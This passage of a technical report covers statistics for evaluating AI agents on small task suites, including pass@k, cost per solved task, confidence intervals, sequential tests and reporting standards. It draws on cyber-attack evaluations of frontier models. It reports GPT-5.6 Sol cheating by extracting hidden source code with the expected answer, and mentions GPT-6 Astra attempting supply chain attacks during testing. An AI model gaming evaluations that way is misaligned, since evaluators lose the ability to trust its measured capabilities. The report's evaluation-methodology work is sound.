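The evidence that large budgets help is strongest in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate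 on tasks that take people about 14 hours. An earlier joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found much less benefit. Its success rates rose more slowly after about 150,000 tokens, and a much larger budget barely helped one of its models on Cybench. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement, since AISI finds that newer models gain more from large budgets.

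Low token limits are still useful for comparing models over time. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for these comparisons because, without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI accepts that the capped scores understate what the models can do.

Two agents with one attempt each may therefore have done very different amounts of work. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 made 21. A limit also affects some agents more than others. Kassianik and colleagues capped most attempts at $2.10, then rescored the same runs as if the cap had been $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%. Rescoring works here because the agents weren't told about the cap. An agent told it had only $0.80 might have worked differently.

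A token budget can also be used for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least where the agent builds up work in a computer environment, since each new attempt starts without that work.

### What a solved task costs

Cost per solved task is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt for half the tasks and a 10% chance for the other half. Suppose also that every attempt costs the same and that the agent stops working on a task after its first success.

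| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Average attempts per task | Attempts per solved task | Attempts per extra task solved by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 63.5% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 70.5% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 10.0 |

The number of attempts per solved task rises because the agent solves the easy tasks first. After one attempt, nine in ten of the unsolved tasks are hard. If every task instead had a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, up to five attempts would solve 97% of them, and the number of attempts per solved task would stay at 2.0.

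Huang proves more generally that retries never lower the cost per solved task if attempts are independent, each task's chance of success stays fixed and every attempt costs the same. Under these assumptions, retries raise the cost whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Allowing two attempts multiplies the cost by exactly 1 + τ²/pass@2, where τ² is the variance of success probabilities between tasks. In the example, this factor is 1 + 0.16/0.59 = 1.27, which raises the cost from 2.0 to 2.5.

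He also used public records of repeated runs to measure the increase. The OpenHands agent, using GPT-5, solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. Its average cost per solved task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, but each extra task solved cost $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. A user who values a solved task at $5 should therefore allow only two attempts, even though the average cost with up to four is far below $5.

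Four attempts raised the cost per solved task by 90% for OpenHands and by a typical 77% across twelve other agent configurations on the same 500 tasks. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the increase across four configurations was 24%. The increase thus depends heavily on the benchmark and the agent. Huang's calculation also assumes that the user learns after each attempt whether it worked, which is realistic for a repair with a good test suite but not for a legal memo.

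Raising the budget for each attempt can lower the cost per solved task at first, because fewer runs stop before they can succeed. A very large budget can raise the cost again, because more is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found this pattern on difficult cyber tasks and suggest looking for the budget at which the cost per solved task is lowest.

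### Attempts, tokens or money

Attempts are easy to count, and pass@k statistics require them. They are a fair unit for comparing two versions of an agent under the same limits, but a poor one for comparing agents that do very different amounts of work per attempt.

Token counts measure effort within an attempt and don't change when a supplier changes its prices, but a token from one model can cost far more than a token from another. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Token counts are most useful for showing how one model's success changes with its token budget. This matters to safety testers because a budget that is too expensive today may be cheap next year.

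Cost per solved task can mislead when reported without the share of tasks solved. The following Cybench results all come from 117 attempts capped at $2.10 each.

| Model | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.14 |

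GPT-5.6 Sol looks cheapest because it refused 106 attempts almost at once. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, it solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues publish costs three times as high as those in the last column, such as $1.16 for GPT-5.5, because they divide the cost of three passes through the suite by the average number of challenges solved in one. Both calculations rank the models in the same order, but comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other would distort the models' relative costs by a factor of three.

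For a purchase, money is the best common unit, provided it includes the cost of checking the results. Suppose each of the company's 40 attempts cost $5, and a rival's agent solved 7 of the same 10 tasks in single attempts at $20 each. Both evaluations cost $200, so the company's agent costs $22 per solved task and the rival's costs $29. If checking each attempt takes $5 worth of a person's time, the totals rise to $400 and $250, or $44 per solved task for the company's agent and $36 for the rival's.

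## Decisions that rest on small success rates

A buyer and a safety official might both act on a company's report that its agent "solved 9 of 10 tasks". The buyer wants to let the agent pay invoices unchecked, and the official wants to know whether it could break into a corporate network. They need different success rates and worry about different mistakes, so the report may be enough for one and useless to the other.

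The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It puts the purpose of an evaluation first because the choice of tests, scoring and reporting all depend on it.

### The rate that each decision needs

The buyer's agent gets one attempt at each invoice, so the buyer needs pass@1. If the agent will repeat the same job every night and a single failure is expensive, the buyer needs pass^k instead. Agent B from the first section, with a 90% chance of success on every task, would have only a 4% chance of getting through thirty nights without a failure.

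An attacker can usually try again and needs only one success, so the safety official needs pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker could make. That number depends on the attacker's budget and the target. A failed attempt on an unmonitored network wastes little more than computing time, but on a well-defended network it may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder, in which case the pass@k formulas no longer apply.

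If a report doesn't say how many attempts the agent had at each task, the buyer may overestimate the agent's reliability and the official may underestimate its danger. If the company allowed five attempts per task, a buyer who takes 90% for a single-attempt rate expects one failure in ten tasks and could get six. The official might be reassured by a 10% success rate from testers who tried each of ten dangerous tasks once. But if the agent has a 10% chance on each attempt at every task, an attacker who tries each one twenty times will solve about 88% of them.

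Some reports use both kinds of rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a suite of full attack scenarios, and says the model solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges "at least once". The second figure suits the official's question only if the number of attempts is also given. With ten attempts per challenge, solving 20 of 22 would be compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 21% to 91%.

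### Turning an interval into a decision

Suppose the company made single attempts, its ten tasks are a random sample of the buyer's work, and the buyer needs a success rate of at least 80%. The 95% credible interval of 59% to 98% includes 80%, so it doesn't settle the matter. A more useful number is the probability that the true rate exceeds 80%. With a uniform prior, the posterior after 9 of 10 is Beta(10, 2), and the probability that the rate exceeds t is

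1 − 11t^10 + 10t^11.

| Required success rate | Probability that the agent meets it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.30 |

Whether 0.68 is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let D be the cost of deploying an agent that falls short and W the cost of waiting when the agent is good enough. If π is the probability that it is good enough, deploying has an expected cost of (1 − π)D and waiting has an expected cost of πW. Deploying is cheaper when

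π > D/(D + W).

If wrongly deploying is nine times as bad as wrongly waiting, the buyer should deploy only if the probability that deploying is right is at least 0.9. Here it is only 0.68, so the buyer should wait. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the buyer should deploy. The choice switches from deploying to waiting when wrongly deploying becomes about 2.1 times as bad.

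At nine to one, the choice of prior doesn't matter much. The optimist's Beta(8, 2) prior from the section on intervals gives a probability of 0.76, and the sceptic's gives less than 0.01. Both are below 0.9, so both the optimist and the sceptic should wait. The buyer could pay for more tests. Seven more successes in a row would raise the uniform-prior probability to just above 0.9, and the chance of that is 36% given the results so far.

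This rule treats an agent with a 79% success rate as no better than one with a 30% rate. That is reasonable if deployment is hard to reverse, as when the buyer signs a long contract or lets staff go. In other cases, the buyer loses money on each failure but can stop at any time. If a failed invoice loses four times what a successful one gains, the break-even success rate is again 80%, but the decision now depends only on the posterior mean. That mean is 83%, so using the agent for the next invoice is slightly profitable on average. Two buyers with the same data and the same 80% requirement can therefore correctly reach opposite decisions.

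### How many tasks a claim needs

A seller or regulator may want a claim that doesn't depend on a prior, such as "above 90%, with 95% confidence". An agent with a true rate of exactly 90% passes n tasks in a row with probability 0.9^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. The claim therefore requires 29 successes in a row. An evaluator who decides beforehand to allow one or two failures needs more tasks.

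| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Claiming that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time requires 299 consecutive failures. With ten tasks, a perfect score supports only the claim that the success rate is above 74%, and a score of 9 out of 10 supports only a rate above 60%.

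Evaluations of these sizes can justify the claim, but a good agent may still be unlikely to pass them. An agent with a true success rate of 95% is above the 90% threshold, yet it has only a 23% chance of passing 29 tasks in a row. To have an 80% chance of showing that this agent's rate is above 90%, an evaluator would need almost 200 tasks and a rule that allowed about a dozen failures.

A claim about a whole field also needs attempts at different tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) includes a test in which the model had to cut the loading times of every page in a web app, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. That isn't quite enough to support a claim of "above 90%" even for this one task, because with one failure the claim requires 46 attempts. As evidence about web development in general, the 40 attempts count as one task.

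### Stopping early by a rule fixed in advance

Because long tasks are expensive, evaluators may want to run them one at a time and stop when the result is clear. Without a rule designed for repeated checks, this raises the error rate. Suppose an evaluator checks after every task whether the results support "above 80%" according to the table, and stops as soon as they do. An agent with a true rate of exactly 80% gets several chances to pass by luck, first after 14 tasks, then after 22, 30 and so on. It has a 12% chance of passing within 50 tasks, rather than the intended 5%.

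Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an evaluator check the results after every task while still controlling the chance of a wrong decision. The evaluator first chooses a success rate that is good enough, say 90%, and one that is unacceptable, say 70%. A success is 0.9/0.7 = 9/7 times as likely from a 90% agent as from a 70% agent, and a failure is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 times as likely. The evaluator starts a running ratio at 1 and multiplies it by 9/7 after each success and by 1/3 after each failure. The agent passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. These limits, 0.95/0.05 and its inverse, hold the chance of passing a 70% agent and the chance of failing a 90% agent to about 5% each.

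An agent passes the test if it succeeds on its first 12 tasks and fails the test if it fails its first three. After 9 successes in 10 tasks the ratio is 3.2, so the test would continue, and the company's agent would pass after eight more successes in a row. A test with a fixed number of tasks and the same error rates needs 41 tasks. The sequential test needs around 24 on average for an agent with a 90% success rate and around 20 for one with a 70% rate. Agents near 80% take longest, averaging nearly 40 tasks, so the evaluator should also set a maximum in advance and decide what happens if the test reaches it.

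A buyer with a well-founded prior can ignore why the evaluator stopped testing, because the Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the results. The calculation with Beta(10, 2) is the same whether the company planned ten tasks or decided to stop after ten. But a regulator who applies the same decision rule to hundreds of vendors cares how often a bad agent passes, and this does depend on the stopping rule. A vendor who controls when to stop can raise its chance of passing by stopping when the results look good.

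A sequential test also needs the tasks in random order. If the evaluator runs the easy ones first, the agent may pass before it attempts a hard one.

### When the agent never succeeds

Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability usually hope for a score of zero. But after ten failed attempts at one task, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is still 25.9%, and an attacker with that chance would have a 95% probability of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Showing with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success would require about 5,840 failures in a row.

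Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, the hardest tier of its FrontierCyber suite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that there were seven of them. If these were a random sample of Elite-level challenges, zero successes in seven would put an upper bound of 35% on the model's success rate. The difficulty labels may also be unreliable, since the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

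A zero or low score may also reflect the test rather than the agent's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's 9% on Cybench, for example, came from refusals. A confidence interval would not have revealed this, and a safety case built on the score would have been badly wrong.

### Milestones and expert help

When Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), agents failed most dangerous tasks. Estimating their success rates by counting only complete successes could have required hundreds of thousands of runs, and the paper proposed ways around this problem.

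The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, estimate its success rate there, and multiply the rates. For a task with two stages that each succeed one time in twenty, the overall rate is 1 in 400. A hundred runs of the whole task would usually contain no success, and about 95 of them would fail in the first stage. Running each stage a hundred times instead costs about the same and reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of more than nine.

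If the agent never gets past a stage, the expert best-of-N method can estimate its success rate. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, ordered by the probability it assigns to them, and a human expert chooses the first one that would make progress. Choosing the i-th continuation multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so an agent that needs more help gets a lower estimate.

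Later in 2024, other researchers checked both methods on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure the true success rates. The tasks combined terminal commands, Python programs, logic and mathematics. The models, mostly GPT-4o, attempted each full task and each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the milestone method's interval contained the measured rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it would in practice, the intervals missed the measured rate for seven of the ten.

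The estimates were mostly too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high. They were too low because agents found routes that the milestones excluded, such as completing stages in a different order, skipping some, or guessing. In one task, an agent that had failed a stage could still guess that stage's answer correctly one time in twelve.

Expert best-of-N did worse, with estimates almost unrelated to the measured rates. Even when the model's top suggestion at a step is right, the formula halves the estimate, so ten trivial extra steps, such as printing a line of text, would divide it by 1,024 without making the task noticeably harder. The researchers instead proposed counting the share of continuations at each step that make progress. This tracked the measured rates better on their ten tasks, but it too relied on doubtful assumptions. They advised against using any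 of these methods, including their own, for critical decisions, and trusted only the plain count of whole successes.

Evaluators have since used milestones more modestly, to report partial progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the number of complete successes on a 32-step simulated attack and, separately, the average number of steps completed, without multiplying the steps into a probability. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 steps on average, a warning sign that would have been missed if only complete successes had been reported. For rates that are low but not zero, the forecasting methods of Kazdan and colleagues use whole attempts, so they need no assumptions about the agent's route, but they do assume a shape for the distribution of difficulty.

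The more common problem in 2026 is that the best agents succeed too often. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one.

### Twelve runs against one network

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 of 10 is 7% to 65%. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A single genuine success would support that conclusion, so the width of the interval hardly affects it.

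The width of the confidence interval matters for claims about progress. According to The Decoder, a newer version of the model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large between them would occur 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, provides better evidence. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

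AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower bound of GPT-6 Astra's Clopper-Pearson interval from 72% to 62%, which changes nothing important.

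These intervals apply only to Zero Energy, which is a sample of one well-defended network. One success in one trial has an interval of 2.5% to 100%, so nobody could use the twelve runs to estimate what share of companies the model could break into.

AISI used them to answer a different question. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its safety framework. One criterion for that tier is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The criterion concerns whether the model can do this at all, so repeated runs add little after the first success. It is more important to check that the success was real and that the target was hardened.

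On both points, the conditions of the test matter more than the number of runs. Thesis9 reports that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems. These conditions probably made the attack easier, though a small network also offers fewer ways in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. However, AISI considers the results a lower bound on the models' abilities and says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

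Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Results from one simulated network are weak evidence about any particular company, but the cost rule supports the advice. If a successful attack would cost a company 99 times as much as a review that prevents it, the review is worthwhile whenever the probability of such an attack exceeds about 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per successful run was about $168, so an attacker with similar costs could make nearly 60 attempts for $10,000. With even a 5% chance of success per attempt, the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts were independent and no defender intervened.

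### Five tasks before a release

Developers use small suites when deciding how to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes how Anthropic assessed the model against several thresholds. In September, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of its own development that it could attribute to AI, and described external testing as consistent with this finding.

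As part of the external testing, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. If an agent passes five of five, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 55%. But even a precise success rate on five tasks would not show whether AI had doubled the speed of a company's research, because that also depends on how much of the research resembles the tasks and what else slows it down. METR accordingly treated its tests as one part of a preliminary assessment of how much the model might speed up Anthropic's research. It said the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold.

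METR later relied on even fewer tasks when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify (METR, 2026). It based this judgment primarily on one task, a constrained race to train a small language model, together with information from Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with its researchers. A strong result on one hard task can be good evidence that a model has improved, but it provides little information about how much the model has improved on other work.

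How evaluators grade runs can change the result more than chance does. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If three of the company's nine successes had involved cheating, an evaluator could count all nine and report 9 of 10 (90%), count the three as failures and report 6 of 10 (60%), or discard them and report 6 of 7 (86%). The binomial formula gives a standard error for each rate but doesn't determine which one to report.

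Weak elicitation (failing to get a model's best performance) can have just as large an effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that it leads evaluators to underestimate what a model can do, and that too much tuning to the test can also distort the result. Chance error shrinks as an evaluator adds tasks, but these errors do not. The standard error is at most 16 percentage points with ten tasks attempted once each and at most 5 with a hundred, so a 10-point bias that was hard to notice on the small suite becomes the main error on the large one.

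Choosing which tasks to report can bias a success rate even when every task is graded correctly. A vendor whose agent solves 18 of 30 tasks can get any score from 0 to 10 by choosing which ten tasks to publish.

### Eight tasks and the best expert on each

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. For each of eight tasks, the model has up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. It designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments in every attempt. The score is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. Each model attempted every task six times, except Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which refused one of the tasks and were scored on the other seven.

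Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The multiplier thus compares a model's average performance with the best of the few experts on each task, not the best of all 24. This baseline is already demanding, and more experts per task would have raised it further.

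The published interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples tasks and then runs within each task. Multipliers for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. With only seven tasks, a bootstrap interval is usually too narrow (see the section on repeated attempts). A t interval based on the same spread would run from roughly 0.9 to 5.7, which includes 1, or parity with the experts. The evidence that the model beats the baseline is therefore weaker than the published interval suggests.

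Treating the refusal as missing data is reasonable in a study of ability, and scoring everyone on the same seven tasks barely changed the result. But a laboratory that wanted to delegate its research to the model would have to count the refusal as a failure.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score. All models face nearly the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard task moves their scores together and affects comparisons between them less than it affects each score, as in the paired tests described earlier. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing time used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Which trend to use depends on whether a decision rests on how fast the computing time needed for experiments is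 falling or how fast the best achievable result is improving.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the first trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the multiplier grows as fast in large laboratories as on these tasks. Eight tasks can support a claim that models are improving quickly at this kind of problem, but extending that claim to large laboratories requires separate evidence, which more tasks of the same kind would not provide.

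Real research problems rarely come with a clean score, so choosing tasks that have one could bias the results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scores visible. The result still suggests that choosing tasks with clear scores could change the multiplier by a factor of two.

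### Reading runs instead of counting them

Some evaluators doubt that counting successes is the right way to use a few long runs. In an open-world evaluation, they give an agent a small number of long, realistic tasks and study in detail what it does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes this as an emerging field and cites Kapoor and colleagues (2026).

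The case for reading transcripts is strongest when tasks are long and few. If each five-hour run is graded only as pass or fail, ten runs leave an interval about 40 percentage points wide around the success rate. The transcript of each run contains thousands of decisions. A reader can see whether the agent found a general method or got lucky, and whether a failure came from a wrong idea or from a mistyped password that a better harness would have caught.

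Several of the results above depended on such reading. A success count couldn't have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted a hidden answer. In Zero Energy, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools. Thesis9 reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour before in its simulated networks. The behaviour is direct evidence about whether the models could attack a network unlike any they had met, which a result of 12 of 12 doesn't settle. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although METR's 38 tasks had not set an upper bound. It based this judgement partly on the model sometimes misreading subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focusing on the wrong measures of success.

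Reading can also suggest what to fix. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A developer can act on this observation, whereas a multiplier only shows room for improvement.

A careful account of two runs can't show how often the agent behaves as described. If an agent handles invoices well in the runs somebody read but pays the wrong supplier in one run out of ten, the buyer needs to know that failure rate. Readers also tend to remember striking behaviour, and once they know that a run failed, they can find a mistake in it to blame. A vendor who chooses which runs to describe has as much freedom to make the agent look good as one who chooses the tasks.

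One well-documented run is better evidence that an agent can do something than a percentage without details, but showing that it does so reliably requires counting successes and failures. An evaluator can use the same runs for both purposes by recording every outcome, choosing at random which runs to read, and writing down beforehand what would count as a lucky success or an excusable failure. For the company's ten tasks, the evaluator should read the failed run even if it isn't selected, because the buyer most needs to know whether the agent stopped and asked for help or reported that the invoice had been paid.

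## What a report should state

Most published agent results omit facts needed for the calculations in the earlier sections. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *FLYAOC*, list five influential agent benchmarks (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) whose papers gave success rates without formal confidence intervals or significance tests. They attribute this to cost, since one task can require a long run with a paid model.

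Cost explains why evaluators make only one attempt per task, but they can still report an interval, because Wilson's formula needs only the number of tasks and the number solved. In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, agents search 16,898 papers for known facts about 100 fruit-fly genes, and the intervals come from resampling the genes in existing runs. Zhang and colleagues explain that these intervals don't cover variation between reruns. Measuring that variation would have been affordable for some models. One of their agents cost about $0.40 per gene with GPT-5-mini and $15.81 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a second pass over all the genes would have cost about $40 with GPT-5-mini and $1,600 with Sonnet.

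In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured gaps in reporting on a much larger scale. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked which details accompanied each score.

| Missing detail | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% |
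| Limit on generated tokens | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agentic benchmarks only) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agentic benchmarks only) | 100% |

These figures describe the records that Reuel and colleagues could collect, many of them from leaderboards and evaluation software. Some of the missing details may be in a paper or code repository, but a reader who finds the score on a leaderboard won't see them. Developers' records were the least complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, developers reported 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders reported 16.6%.

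Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of the pairs had only one reporter. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling error, which makes it unsuitable for small suites. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, and two evaluators each run it once on every task, their scores will differ by at least ten percentage points 69% of the time.

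The basic settings in this audit are temperature and the token limit, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for agents. They don't specifically include the number of attempts per task, so an evaluator could report every setting without telling readers whether a score is pass@1 or pass@5.

### What existing guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising a score beyond the benchmark's intended scope. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item,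 and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's news list showed no final version in early December. NIST is now consulting on a different draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure what people can do only with AI's help.

The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. It advises evaluators to choose how many tasks and attempts to run by weighing statistical power against cost. Evaluators who change their protocol during the evaluation should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The guide does not cover agentic evaluations or the interpretation of results, although many of its practices also apply to agents.

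For agents, the network refers evaluators to NIST's draft, to Rabanser and colleagues' work on reliability, and to two other documents. METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* is a worked example of a whole evaluation. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), is mainly about whether tasks and graders work as intended. Zhu and colleagues found, for instance, that τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes, an error that no confidence interval would reveal.

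None of these documents is binding. The closest thing to a binding rule is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which legally obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Nobody could reproduce an agent's score without knowing the number of attempts and the budget for each, so a signatory arguably has to record both. The three requirements don't by themselves set a minimum number of attempts or a method for calculating the interval.

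### Whether to require repeated attempts

NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, because one attempt per task doesn't reveal the difference between Agent A and Agent B from the first section. The Princeton researchers use five attempts per task in their own work. They also want reports to include each task's variation between runs, and they say that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliability.

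The argument is convincing for claims about consistency, but a universal rule could make other estimates worse. An evaluator who has 50 tasks and can make only 50 runs would have to drop 40 tasks to attempt each of the others five times. The remaining ten tasks would give a much less precise estimate of the task-population rate than a single attempt at each of the 50.

Five attempts are also too few to establish that an agent is reliable on a particular task (see the section on task difficulty). A better rule would require every evaluator to publish the number of attempts, but require repeats only for claims about reliability or the benefit of retries. Evaluators who can't run every task twice could repeat a random half of the tasks, chosen beforehand, to estimate roughly how often results change.

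### A minimum record

Every report should name the model version and the harness, and define what counted as success. Stating ten more items would prevent most of the misreadings described so far.

| Item | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Taking a pass@5 for a single-attempt rate, or a rate on these tasks for a rate on all similar tasks |
| Source and selection of tasks | Treating hand-picked tasks as a random sample |
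| Number of tasks (M) | Giving 9 of 10 the same weight as 900 of 1,000 |
| Attempts per task (N) | Counting 100 attempts at ten tasks as 100 tasks |
| Retry rule | Applying the pass@k formulas to attempts that used feedback from earlier ones |
| Budget per attempt | Comparing an agent limited to $1 with one that could spend $50 |
| Handling of faults | Overlooking failures that the evaluator reran or dropped |
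| Successes on each task | Assuming that all tasks were equally hard |
| Interval method | Taking variation between reruns for uncertainty about new tasks |
| Number of configurations tried | Taking the best of twenty scores for a typical one |

A report should state its retry rule, including what the agent sees between attempts, who picks the final answer, and whether the evaluator stops at the first success. If the evaluator stops early, the report should also state which attempt succeeded on each solved task.

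A report should state the number of successes on each task, because totals don't show how the successes were distributed. Suppose an agent made five attempts at each of ten tasks, succeeded in 30 of the 50 attempts, and solved nine of the tasks at least once. It might have succeeded 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 times, in which case it never failed on half the tasks. Or it might have succeeded 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 times, in which case it failed at least once on every task. The standard error of the task-population rate is 14 points in the first case and 7 in the second, which readers can calculate if they have the ten counts.

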